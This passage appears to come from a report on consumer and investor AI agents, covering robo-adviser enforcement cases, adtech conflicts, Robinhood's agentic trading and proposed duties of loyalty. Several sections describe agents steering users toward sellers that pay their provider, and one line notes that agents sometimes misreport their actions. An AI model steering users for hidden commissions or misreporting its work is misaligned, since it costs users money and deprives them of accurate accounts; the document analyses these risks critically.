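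More informative search can also weaken price competition. In a made-up example, a quick check finds each of two caterers suitable for 90 per cent of customers, and a thorough check finds each suitable for 50 per cent. Among customers who find at least one suitable caterer, the proportion who find only one rises from 18 per cent after a quick check to 67 per cent after a thorough one. Customers with only one suitable caterer can't threaten to hire the other, so both caterers can charge more. In the model by Lucier and colleagues, everyone searches with the same technology, but if only some customers had agents, the rest could face the higher prices without the better information.

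*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gives an example in which the more accurate agent may be worse for consumers. Two simulated sellers offered subscriptions with complicated fees, and each chose one of three markups and one of three ways to describe the fees. A language model that worked out the costs with a calculator picked a best offer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for one that received the correct totals.

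Ning then calculated which prices the sellers would choose, given how each agent responded. In the equilibrium worst for consumers, they kept 33 units of surplus with the calculator and 53 with the totals. An agent's mistakes hurt its user more when they come at high markups, because they let a seller keep charging those markups. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the advantage of the totals ranged from −13 to 34 when Ning resampled the scenarios and solved for the equilibria again.

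Agents can also save money by waiting for a better price. Suppose a price changes every day and is equally likely to be anywhere from $80 to $120, and a shopper has three days to buy. Her best rule is to buy on the first day if the price is below $95, on the second if it is below $100, and on the third at any price. She then pays about $92 on average instead of $100. *Strategic Buying Agents* (Fu and Hu, 2026) derives more general rules of this type and finds that they perform competitively on the price histories of 367 Amazon products. Language models seemed to do better when they chose a rule and estimated its inputs than when they decided directly whether to wait.

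Fu and Hu take prices as given, which is reasonable while few people use such agents. If most shoppers waited, a seller would sell little on expensive days and might stop varying the price. If the price stayed at $100, shoppers with agents would lose their $8 saving, and shoppers without agents would pay the same on average as before.

### Many investors with similar agents

In financial markets, agents can affect other people by trading alike, because their errors then do not cancel out. Suppose 10,000 savers have $100,000 each, and each saver's agent typically puts 10 percentage points too much or too little into shares. If each error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error in the average of n agents is

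σ√(1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

If the errors are independent, this is 0.1 percentage points, or $1 million of the savers' combined $1 billion. If their correlation is 0.25, it is 5 points, or $50 million, and adding more savers hardly reduces the percentage. Each saver's own error is the same size in both cases, so she could not detect the correlation from her account.

Similar trades by many agents can make markets more stable or less. When robo-advisers rebalance portfolios after share prices fall, they buy shares, which supports the price. Agents that sell after a fall, perhaps to stay within a limit on volatility, push prices down further. An investor who has no agent and has to sell at the same time will get less for her shares, while one with spare cash can buy at the lower price.

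The evidence that agents' users behave alike is mostly indirect. After Vanguard's clients joined its robo-adviser, the range of their shareholdings narrowed, and most clients' holdings then changed in a similar way over time. VoxEU's *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT's preferences about risk, time and other matters varied less than people's. But those experiments used an early model, and the twelve models Buchanan and Foster tested differed almost fourfold in risk aversion. Savers who use different models should therefore trade less alike than savers who all use the same one.

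Many people could be affected, since Choukhmane and colleagues note that more people may already get financial guidance from language models than from human advisers. But asking for guidance does not always lead to a trade. The models in their simulations also did not rebalance portfolios, so they would produce fewer simultaneous trades than robo-advisers do.

None of these studies measured whether agents' trades moved market prices. To find out, researchers would need trading records that identify which orders came from agents. They could then test whether agents buy together or sell together more often than other investors do, and whether prices move with the agents' orders and later reverse.

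## Conflicts of interest and legal duties

A seller that cannot sway an agent's choice with badges or discounts may be able to pay the company that provides the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for an item at less than $500. Her agent finds it at one seller for $425 and at another for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed her instruction, and she may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A limit of $430 would have prevented this, but she would have needed to know roughly what the best price was to set it.

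How far a provider will go depends on how much business it risks. Suppose the seller pays it a commission m, and the user loses L compared with her best option. Suppose also that each dollar users lose costs the provider k dollars in future business, because some of them notice and leave. Steering the user is then profitable if

m > kL

If the commission is $20 and the user's loss is $25, steering is profitable when k is below 0.8. If k is 0.1, the same commission makes steering profitable for any loss below $200. For many agents k is probably low, since few readers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues noticed that an assistant was steering them.

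Van Loo (2026) notes in the law review article *Consumer Agents* that shopping and financial tools rely mostly on commissions and advertising, which gives the companies behind them a reason to push sales and favour the sellers that pay. According to a recent lawsuit, the shopping app Honey promised to look for coupon codes but applied worse coupons that earned it a kickback. Before the mortgage crisis that began in 2007, mortgage brokers earned more for placing borrowers in loans with higher interest rates. Van Loo argues that people are less on their guard with a broker than with a car dealer, because the broker seems to be on their side.

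Providers that sell advertising still have some reason to serve users well. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a language-model service that sells both advertising and subscriptions. Advertising makes the service less useful, for example when a sponsored comparison favours a product that suits the user less well. But a better service also makes the advertising more valuable.

Users can sometimes undo an agent's steering toward sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve language models and found that a user's short request for a comparison removed the effect in all of them. However, according to the paper, teaching users to ask better questions does not address harmful sponsored products. Asking for a comparison also helps only if the user reads the comparison before the agent buys.

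### Schwab's free robo-adviser

In 2015, the US broker Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser that charged no advisory fee. It kept part of every client's portfolio in cash, which it moved to Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the cash at a higher rate than it paid the clients and kept the difference, according to *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment firms.

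*SEC Brings Robo-Adviser Case Against Charles Schwab for Misleading Clients* (Bergen, Bednar and Shamailova, 2022) summarises the SEC's order, which alleges that Schwab's managers decided clients would hold an average of 12.5 per cent of their assets in cash so that the company would not need to charge a fee. The proportion ranged from 6 per cent in the most aggressive portfolio to 29.4 per cent in the most conservative. Schwab applied its methods for building a good portfolio only after setting these proportions, which it treated as a fixed constraint.

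Such a constraint can never improve the best available portfolio and usually makes it worse. The SEC found that, according to Schwab's own data, the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions without reducing their risk.

If the money could have earned 2 percentage points a year more in another safe investment, the cost to clients would have been as follows.

| Portfolio | Held in cash | Cost per year | Cost on $100,000 |
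|---|---|---|---|
| Most aggressive | 6% | 0.12% | $120 |
| Average | 12.5% | 0.25% | $250 |
| Most conservative | 29.4% | 0.59% | $588 |

The most cautious clients would have paid almost five times as much as the boldest for the same service. They were also the least likely to suspect a problem, because cautious investors expect to hold some cash. With a tracking volatility of 2 per cent, a client who lost 0.25 per cent a year would need 256 years of returns to detect the loss by the test used earlier for hidden shortfalls.

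#### What Schwab told its clients

Schwab advertised the service as having no advisory fees and no hidden fees. In its brochures, it said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. It also mentioned that its bank earned more when clients held more cash, but called this a potential conflict of interest and suggested that portfolio theory would mitigate it. The SEC considered the conflict real because Schwab had chosen the cash levels to meet revenue targets.

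Before the launch, Schwab disclosed in an earlier brochure that clients would hold more cash than at other services because they paid no fee, and that this could hurt their returns in a rising market. It removed details of the conflict after critical press coverage in February 2015.

In the 2022 settlement, Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to give up almost $46 million in profits and pay more than $5 million in interest and a $135 million penalty. The total, about $187 million, was to go to the affected clients. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing.

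The total was about four times what Schwab had earned from the cash between March 2015 and November 2018. A provider that cared only about money and expected sanctions on this scale would still expect to profit from the practice if it put the chance of getting caught below about one in four. Damage to its reputation would make the practice less attractive.

Bergen and colleagues point out that the SEC objected to what Schwab said about the cash and did not allege that holding it was wrong in itself. The SEC also alleged that the cash reduced clients' returns by about as much as an advisory fee would have. The average client may therefore have done no worse than at a rival that charged a fee openly, but could not compare the two prices. A conservative client probably paid more than they would have elsewhere.

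Schwab continues the arrangement but discloses it more plainly. It has paid 3.21 per cent on the robo-adviser's cash since 1 June 2026, and warns that clients might earn more in the money market funds it offers. It also states that its bank earns income on the cash in every strategy.

### Broken promises about tax-loss harvesting

The SEC brought its first cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, which then managed over $11 billion. Wealthfront told clients of its tax-loss harvesting service that it would monitor all their accounts for wash sales, the quick repurchases that cancel the tax benefit. The SEC (2018) found that for more than three years it did not, and that wash sales occurred in at least 31 per cent of the enrolled accounts during that time. Wealthfront paid a penalty of $250,000, a little over $2 for each $100,000 it managed.

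The other case concerned Hedgeable, a much smaller firm. It published comparisons of its clients' returns with those of two competitors, but included less than 4 per cent of its own accounts, and these had done better than average. Its figures for the competitors were not based on their actual trading models. Hedgeable paid $80,000. Firms that publish such comparisons exploit clients' tendency to rely on past results.

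Betterment, another large robo-adviser, promised to scan clients' accounts every day for losses to harvest, then switched to every other day without telling them, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023). It also failed to disclose a programming constraint that affected some clients, and two coding errors prevented the software from harvesting losses for others. The SEC (2023) calculated that these problems cost more than 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits between 2016 and 2019. Betterment agreed to pay $9 million for distribution to the affected clients. Neither Betterment nor the two firms in the 2018 cases admitted or denied the findings.

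These cases involved careless or misleading promises rather than commissions, but the clients were in much the same position as Schwab's clients. The average loss at Betterment was about $160 per account, and account statements do not show missed tax savings. An SEC examination led to the Betterment investigation, and examinations also contributed to the Schwab case. Unlike clients, inspectors can compare a firm's promises with its records and code.

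### Advertising platforms that bid for their customers

An investment adviser's conflict of interest usually concerns which product the client buys. A platform that runs both an ad auction and the advertiser's autobidder also has a conflict over price, because it earns more when the advertiser pays more. Aggarwal and colleagues note that either the platform or an outside company can own the autobidder. When the platform owns it, the same company bids for competing advertisers and collects the winning bids.

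The platform can profit even if its autobidder stays within every budget and meets every target. Suppose an advertiser has $1,000 to spend and will pay at most $12.50 per conversion. Website owners want to receive $8 for the ads that produce each conversion, and the autobidder can buy those ads through the platform's exchange or a rival's.

| | Platform's exchange | Rival exchange |
|---|---|---|
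| Exchange's share of the payment | 20% | 10% |
| Cost per conversion | $10.00 | $8.89 |
| Conversions for $1,000 | 100 | 112 |
| Platform's income from the exchange | $200 | $0 |

The advertiser gets 12 fewer conversions if the autobidder always chooses the platform's exchange. Her dashboard still shows a cost well below her limit, so she has no obvious reason to complain.

#### The case against Google

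The European Commission made a similar finding about Google in September 2025, in a statement that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. It found that Google Ads, which buys ads for advertisers, avoided competing exchanges and bid mainly on AdX, Google's own exchange for ads on other companies' websites. This made AdX the most attractive exchange for websites selling ad space and strengthened Google's ability to charge high fees.

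Google's software for websites also gave AdX the best rival bid before AdX bid. A bidder that knows the best rival offer is $5 can win with $5.01 even if it would have paid $7. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the Commission found that the abuse had gone on since at least 2014 and that Google was dominant in both the tools advertisers use to buy such ads and the software websites use to sell them.

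The Commission fined Google almost €3 billion and ordered it to end the conflicts of interest. It had earlier warned that rules about Google's behaviour would probably not be enough and suggested separating AdX from the buying tools. Its decision did not order this separation, as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU Antitrust Decision on Google Adtech* explains. Google had 60 days to propose a solution and said it would appeal, according to Engadget's *EU fines Google $3.5 billion over adtech antitrust violations*.

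The findings concern competition between exchanges, and the Commission's statement includes no estimate of how much individual advertisers lost. The findings also do not cover ads on Google's own search pages, where there is no rival exchange to avoid.

#### What might discipline a platform

A platform can argue that it bids better than outsiders because it sees far more of the market. *PlatformBid* (2026) presents a test for autobidders designed from the platform's point of view, since earlier tests assumed independent buying tools. Its new bidding method improved a performance measure called target cost by 0.68 per cent in a live trial. This improvement does not show how the platform will use the method. The paper also leaves out auction design and does not explicitly model relationships between advertisers.

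Platforms can also point out that advertisers may take their money elsewhere. In *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (2024), each platform runs an autobidder for each advertiser, who sets a separate target on each platform. She moves her money until the last dollar earns the same return on every platform. A platform without rivals does best with a first-price auction if its bidders are value maximisers that each use a single multiplier, but with enough competition for advertisers' money, a second-price auction often earns it more.

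Suppose an advertiser wins 100 conversions with a bid of $5 and would win 10 more with a bid of $6. In a first-price auction where she makes the same bid for everything, her bill rises from $500 to $660, so the extra conversions cost $16 each. In a second-price auction, the higher bid does not change what she pays for the first 100, so the extra ones cost at most $6 each. She is therefore more likely to spend additional money on a second-price platform.

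This protects advertisers only if they know what their last dollar earned on each platform, which their dashboards do not show.

Independent bidding tools would help with part of the problem, because a company that doesn't own an exchange has none of its own to favour and could move an advertiser's money to whichever exchange was cheapest. It would still need data from the platforms, and it could have other conflicts of interest. If it charged a percentage of spending, for example, it would earn more by using up the whole budget. It might also target sales that would have happened anyway, as the ad platform did in the experiment by Frick and colleagues. Competition from these tools would put more pressure on platforms if advertisers could compare tools by the additional sales each one produced.

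### What advisers and brokers owe their clients

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to its clients. The adviser must give advice that suits them and put their interests first. It must either remove its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for clients to give informed consent. The duty covers the whole relationship. The SEC has said that robo-advisers have the same obligations as other advisers.

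Brokers mainly carry out trades. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade or an investment strategy. The broker generally has no duty to watch the account afterwards. If the customer thinks of the trade herself, the broker has to carry it out properly but need not consider whether it is wise.

| Who chooses the investment | Main duty under US law |
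|---|---|
| Robo-adviser | Fiduciary duty throughout the relationship |
| Broker that recommends it | Best-interest duty for that recommendation |
| Customer | Broker must execute the order properly |
| Outside AI agent connected to a broker | Unsettled |

Under both duties, a firm can sometimes keep a conflict of interest if the client knows about it. In July 2023, the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive software in their dealings with investors. Disclosing a conflict that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's would not have been enough. The firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Under such a rule, Schwab would probably have had to choose its clients' cash levels as if its bank earned nothing from them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

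### Robinhood's agent accounts

In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its trading platform. The agents might, for example, rebalance a portfolio or automatically buy shares that look oversold (Robinhood, 2026). The service, called Agentic Trading, began as a trial limited to shares, with options, cryptocurrency and futures to follow.

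A Robinhood customer opens a separate account for her agent, which can trade only with the money she puts there. She gets a phone alert for each trade, can see her profits and losses in an activity feed, and can disconnect the agent at any time by pressing a button. The agent shows her a preview of some trades before it places them. Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents, on which customers can set a spending limit and require their approval for every purchase.

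Robinhood's terms give the customer almost all the responsibility. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and that the customer assumes all risk for the agents' orders. It warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information, and may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. Once an AI company has the customer's data, that company's terms apply.

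Suppose a customer puts $5,000 into such an account and asks her agent to invest it cautiously. The agent misunderstands her and loses $2,000 by repeatedly buying and selling a volatile share. The separate account protects the rest of her savings, and the alerts may help her stop the agent sooner. But she bears the loss under Robinhood's terms, and the agent's developer has probably also tried to avoid liability. Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of leading AI models and found that none included an express duty of loyalty and that most put risk on users.

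Robinhood's position is defensible. A broker does not audit the spreadsheets or newsletters that customers use to choose shares, and it cannot easily inspect another company's model. If the law made brokers responsible for every agent, they might allow only their own agents or those of a few partners, and customers would have less choice.

However, besides carrying out orders, Robinhood promotes agentic trading, built the connection for it, and gives customers ideas for strategies. A broker that earns money from each trade also gains when agents trade more often than their users would. Robinhood says that when a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review what the customer asked for and what the agent did, so it seems able to do at least some of the checking that its terms disclaim.

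The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* identifies two existing rules that may apply. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to supervise trading, and the SEC's Market Access Rule requires risk checks before orders reach the market. It is unclear whether trades by customers' own agents satisfy these rules. Robinhood paid $65 million in 2020 to settle SEC charges that it misled customers about how it made money, and FINRA fined it $70 million in 2021 for failures of supervision.

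#### The letter from Congress

On 23 June 2026, a group of House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026) sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about agentic trading and asked for written answers by 31 July. They quoted warnings that match Robinhood's terms but did not name the company.

Several of the questions concern the gap between existing duties. The members asked whether a broker keeps its full obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest, when a customer uses an outside agent. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether it would then have to act in the user's best interest and disclose its conflicts. If developers had to register as advisers, they would take on a fiduciary duty without any new law. Otherwise, a robo-adviser would have far greater duties to its clients than the developer of a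 language-model agent that did the same job would have to its users.

The members also worried that training data could bias models towards certain investments, that agents could act on false information or hidden instructions, and that agents trained on similar data might make similar trades and destabilise markets. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its withdrawn proposal. That proposal covered conflicts at brokers and advisers, so the SEC would probably need to go further to reach independent AI developers.

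### A duty of loyalty for consumer agents

Shopping agents fall outside these investment rules. In the United States, the main law covering them is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Van Loo argues that this law, which dates from 1938, treats agents much like any seller, although consumers trust agents more than sellers. He proposes that lawmakers consider fiduciary duties for some consumer agents, backed by government inspections where justified.

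There are precedents in the law on human intermediaries. Most US insurance brokers must now act with reasonable care and skill, and after the mortgage crisis more courts held that mortgage brokers owed borrowers a fiduciary duty or something close to it. Other laws prevent conflicts by banning certain payments, such as a 1974 statute that prohibits unearned kickbacks in property sales.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, give a more detailed proposal for AI agents. They would require developers and deployers to:

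- disclose commercial relationships that could affect an agent's choices;
- prevent agents from steering users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she consents to something else;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

These duties would apply only when an agent acts for a user, and at first mainly in healthcare and finance. Starting in those fields would make the law easier to introduce, since companies there already have similar duties. But most experiments on steering by language models concern ordinary shopping, which the law would not cover at first.

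#### Who would owe the duty

Lawyers disagree about whether a new statute is necessary. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own, because traditional agency law requires the user to directly control the agent's actions, and the law treats software as a tool. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that existing fiduciary duties can apply to the company that deploys an AI system, depending on how the company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself, and how much users rely on it. A company that advertises an agent as a trusted personal shopper would then be more likely to owe these duties than one that sells a search tool. A statute would settle the question for users and companies sooner than a series of lawsuits.

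It may also be hard to say who was disloyal. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all shape an agent's behaviour. If an agent books an expensive hotel, the cause could be the model's training, a booking site's ranking or a commission to the company that offers the agent. A law could deal with the clearest cases by holding responsible any company that helped to shape the choice and earned more from it. This would not cover a model that favours certain hotels for no commercial reason, because that is a question of the duty of care rather than the duty of loyalty.

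The duty would also be hard to enforce. If an agent overcharges a million users by $25 each, they lose $25 million in total, but hardly any of them will notice, let alone sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that private lawsuits would be enough. Van Loo suggests that businesses could help enforce the duty. In the earlier example, the seller offering the item for $425 lost a sale, so it has a reason to test the agent and complain to a court or regulator.

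In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would require agent providers to register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. The bill was still a discussion draft when Genasci Smith and colleagues published their proposal in August.

#### Would loyal agents cost too much?

Commissions let companies offer agents for free, and a strict duty of loyalty could end that. For example, a free agent might steer its user in one purchase out of ten, costing them $25 each time, while a loyal agent would not do this but might charge $60 a year.

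| Purchases per year | Loss from the free agent's steering | Price of the loyal agent |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $30 | $60 |
| 24 | $60 | $60 |
| 60 | $150 | $60 |

Someone who makes 12 purchases a year is better off with the free agent, and might use no agent at all if the law banned the free one. The heavy user gains $90 by switching to the paid agent, but may not realise it because she sees the $60 price and not the $150 loss.

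A provider can keep its agent loyal without charging users a subscription. Differences between commissions distort an agent's choice, so the provider could accept the same fixed payment from every seller, or pass commissions on to its users. Charging every seller the same percentage would work nearly as well. At 4 per cent, the provider would earn $18 on the $450 item and $17 on the $425 one, so choosing the more expensive item would earn it only $1 more while costing the user $25. The provider would still have a reason to encourage unnecessary purchases, and it would need some way to deal with sellers that refused to pay.

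In 2025, Schwab decided to close a version of its robo-adviser that included human advisers and cost $300 upfront plus $30 a month. InvestmentNews' *As Schwab shutters hybrid robo* (2025) reports that JPMorgan, UBS and U.S. Bank had also pulled back from such services. InvestmentNews' *Schwab's decision to shut down Intelligent Portfolios Premium analyzed* (2026) presents the closure as an example of how hard it is to offer low-cost advice to moderately wealthy clients.

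However, human advisers are expensive with or without a fiduciary duty. Purely automated services developed under that duty, and Wealthfront at one point managed accounts below $10,000 without charge. This suggests that a duty of loyalty need not make automated agents unaffordable. But shopping agents deal with many more sellers and products than robo-advisers do, so checking their compliance could cost more.

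#### Access to sellers' websites

Even a loyal agent is of little use if sellers can block it. Van Loo reports that Amazon has used legal threats and technical barriers to block shopping tools from OpenAI and Perplexity. AutoSlash rebooked customers' rental cars when prices fell, but had to stop offering the service after rental companies denied it account access. PriceZombie, an app that showed past prices, reportedly lost 90 per cent of its revenue within days when Amazon cut off its data.

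Companies usually justify such blocks by citing privacy and security. These concerns can be genuine, since an agent may need a customer's password or payment details. But Van Loo suspects they are often pretexts, because the same companies share data widely with other partners. Blocks can also make agents less loyal to their users. An agent that must pay a lot for data has more reason to take commissions, and one that depends on a large seller's permission is less free to recommend that seller's rivals.

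Van Loo proposes requiring large consumer businesses to give agents access to product information and, if the customer agrees, to her own records. Israel has required retailers to publish prices in a form that software can read, and one study estimated that prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent within two years. The study covered only one market and could not establish whether comparison tools caused the fall.

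Critics object that such laws would force companies to share valuable data and rely on profit-seeking agents to protect consumers. Van Loo acknowledges these concerns, along with the cost of compliance and the limited evidence, but thinks direct regulation of every sales tactic would be more intrusive.

Access could also give the agents' providers too much power. Expedia and other travel sites have charged commissions of 15 per cent or more of the ticket price, and one study estimated that American Airlines lost $35 million to $40 million in three months when a dispute kept it off Expedia and Orbitz. Providers whose agents control access to many customers could demand similar payments from sellers, who might then raise their prices for everyone. A duty of loyalty would limit this power, because an agent could not hide the offer of a seller that refused to pay when that offer was best for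 the user.

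## What disclosure can and cannot do

US investment firms are allowed to keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them, and the proposed duties for AI agents also rely partly on disclosure. How much disclosure protects users depends on what the provider discloses and what users can do with the information.

### Four things a provider can disclose

| What the provider discloses | Loss it could prevent | What the user must be able to do |
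|---|---|---|
| The rule the agent follows | Poor fit | Work out what the rule will do in her case |
| The goal it pursues and who pays for it | Conflicts of interest | Judge how far the payment shifts the agent's choices, then correct for it or leave |
| The record of its actions | Errors and broken promises | Know what the agent should have done |
| Its results against a benchmark | Keeping a bad agent or dropping a good one | Tell skill from luck, and trust the benchmark |

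Some agents follow rules short enough to be useful when disclosed. eBay can describe its proxy bidder in two sentences, and a buyer can then predict every bid. An autobidder's rule is harder to state in full, but one sentence of it would help the shop owner with a target of 125 per cent: "We keep buying until your average return falls to your target, even if the last sales cost more than they earn you." She would then want a record of what those last sales cost, to choose a better target. Nobody can yet write down a rule for a language-model agent that a user could apply to her own purchase.

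Disclosures about payment usually omit the size of the agent's bias, which is what the user most needs to know. In the standard model of delegation, a user who learns the agent's exact bias can correct for it. She can't work out how much to correct from a notice that "we may receive commissions from some sellers". She could act on a notice that the agent chose a $450 offer when the best offer from any seller was $425, and that the provider earned $20 from the choice.

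A record of actions helps only with mistakes that the user can recognise. Betterment's clients could see the trades the software made, but not the losses it failed to harvest. A shopping agent's record should therefore include the offers it rejected. The record should also come from the software's logs rather than the agent's summary, since agents sometimes misreport what they did.

Users need the least understanding to interpret an agent's results against a benchmark, but one user's results take years to become informative. Published results from many users can become informative much sooner. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants with the weaker model could not tell that they had it, but a table of the prices each model obtained would have shown this.

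### When publishing an algorithm makes people worse off

People may change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm judges them. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) models a firm that uses software to decide whom to hire. The software bases its decisions on education, which makes people more productive, and on a trait that is merely more common among talented people, such as wearing glasses. Applicants know that education counts but learn about the glasses only if the firm publishes its algorithm.

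Suppose there are 100 applicants, half of them talented, and the firm pays a wage of 10. A talented worker produces 15 and any other worker produces nothing. A degree adds 4 to any worker's output. It costs a talented person 6 and anyone else 12. Forty of the talented applicants wear glasses, as do ten of the others. These numbers are made up, but they satisfy the model's assumptions.

| | Secret algorithm | Published algorithm |
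|---|---|---|
| Whom the firm hires | The 50 people with glasses | The 50 people with degrees |
| Firm's profit | 100 | 450 |
| Average gain to a talented applicant | 8 | 4 |
| Average gain to any other applicant | 2 | 0 |
| Total gain | 600 | 650 |

When the firm publishes the algorithm, every applicant puts on glasses, so the firm learns nothing from the glasses. Talented applicants then have to get a degree to stand out. The firm gains because it hires only talented people, who are also better educated, while both groups of applicants lose. Under the secret algorithm, there is another equilibrium in which talented people also get degrees, but applicants do better in the secret-algorithm equilibrium shown here.

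Wang and colleagues find that applicants and the firm usually disagree about publication. When education is expensive and much cheaper for talented people, publication tends to help the firm and hurt applicants, as in the example. Both sides can gain when education raises productivity enough and its cost is moderate and similar for everyone. Everyone then gets educated and the firm hires them all.

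In this model, the algorithm judges people, whereas a shopping agent judges products on someone's behalf. If the agent's provider publishes its rule, sellers are in the applicants' position and the shopper is in the firm's. Sellers can add a "best seller" line to every product at almost no cost, so if an agent publicly rewards such lines, they will soon stop helping it distinguish between products. An agent that publicly rewards long warranties may get its users longer warranties, although sellers may raise prices to pay for them. Publishing the rule is therefore safer when sellers can satisfy it only by offering something users value.

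### When a duty to explain everything backfires

Competition can also make full explanations costly to consumers. The first chapter of a dissertation by Mohammadi (2025), *Human-AI Interaction in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, written with three co-authors, models two firms that sell a product based on AI, such as car insurance. Each firm chooses how fully to explain its decisions, then its quality and then its price. Explanations cost nothing to provide. A customer's gain from buying is

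V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)x

where V is the basic value of having the product, q is its quality, p is its price, and θ is how much this customer cares about quality. The depth of the explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full one. The last term is her dissatisfaction with an incomplete explanation, where x measures how badly it suits her and t how much this matters. Both θ and x are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across customers.

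Suppose one insurer has a quality of 15 and the other has a quality of 9, and both explain everything. The difference in quality weakens competition, so the first can charge 4 above the cost of serving a customer and the second can charge 2 above it. Customers then gain an average of 3.8 in addition to V. If both insurers offered a quality of 15 and competition pushed their prices down to cost, customers would gain 7.5. With t at 4, half-complete explanations would reduce that gain by an average of 1, to 6.5, which is still more than the 3.8 customers gain with full explanations and weak competition.

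Incomplete explanations can force a weaker insurer to match its rival's quality, because some people who might have accepted its low-quality policy with a full explanation will not buy it without one. Mohammadi and co-authors conclude that a duty to explain everything can hurt consumers when quality is expensive to provide and customers care more about quality and price than about explanations. Such a duty may also make the weaker firm unprofitable and leave the market with a single seller.

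Letting firms decide how much to explain can also harm consumers. The better firm may hold back explanations to avoid a price war, so that its rival keeps enough customers to stay at the cheap end of the market. Consumers would then prefer full explanations from both firms. A minimum level of explanation, or a voluntary industry standard, can be better for consumers than requiring full explanations or having no rule.

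The model gives little reason to keep conflicts of interest secret. Its customers can already see quality and price before they buy, and they like explanations for their own sake rather than using them to discover that an agent serves them badly. The gain from competition may also be temporary, because insurers that compete away their margins have nothing left to pay for high quality.

### Explanations written for regulators

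A regulator can study an explanation that few users would read and ask for one that answers a particular question. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) models a regulator that oversees a company's prediction software but can understand only a simple description of it. The regulator can allow only software simple enough to understand completely, or it can allow complex software and set conditions on the description. In this model, requiring simple software is best only if the company's interests differ greatly from the regulator's or if simple software is nearly as accurate as complex software.

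Blattner and colleagues then built a lender's scoring software from the credit records of over 200,000 borrowers, using more than 500 facts about each. One of their hypothetical regulators wanted similar approval rates for minority and other applicants.

| What the regulator requires | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 percentage points |
| A simple model with a few variables | 3.5 points |
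| A complex model, checked with a general summary | 0.9 points |
| A complex model, checked with a targeted summary | Close to zero |

The general summary covered the variables that best described the score on average, while the targeted one covered those most closely related to differences between the groups. The simple model was completely transparent, but it left most of the gap in place and predicted repayment considerably less well. In a second application, where the regulator worried about losses in a bad economy, a targeted summary again worked best.

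The same approach could work for agents. A general summary of a robo-adviser would probably show, accurately, that age and risk score explain most of a client's portfolio, but it would not reveal a conflict of interest. A targeted test would measure how much cash the software would allocate if the provider earned nothing from that cash. In Schwab's case, this test would have exposed the problem. For an autobidder, a regulator could test how its choice of exchange changes when the platform's fee changes.

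A targeted test depends on the regulator knowing where interests diverge, so providers would still need to disclose who pays them. The test may also miss a conflict that a simple summary cannot capture. Blattner and colleagues note that complex software is less attractive when summaries of it do not reliably reveal the misalignment.

### What people do with the information

#### Information and recommendations

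*Delegating Decision-Making to the Machine* (2018) reports a randomised trial in which older people chose among insurance plans for prescription drugs. Some could use software that gave them information tailored to their needs, and for others the software also gave an algorithm's expert recommendation. The recommendation raised the proportion who switched plans by 8 percentage points, from 28 per cent. The information alone had little effect.

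Some people were already in a good plan, so switching plans is not a measure of welfare. But if people rarely act on information about their own insurance, they will probably be even less likely to act on a general notice about how an agent works. The people most likely to take up the software were also the most likely to switch plans without it, so a voluntary tool may miss the people who need it most.

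#### Telling people about a conflict of interest

The best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest is in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The experiment split 147 students into advisers and estimators, and the estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and read an adviser's suggestion before guessing. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy, while others were paid more when the estimator guessed high.

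| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above adviser's own estimate | Less than $1 | $3.32 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4, so an estimator had to discount it by $4 more to be as accurate as before. Estimators did not discount enough. They made larger errors and earned less with disclosure, while their advisers earned more.

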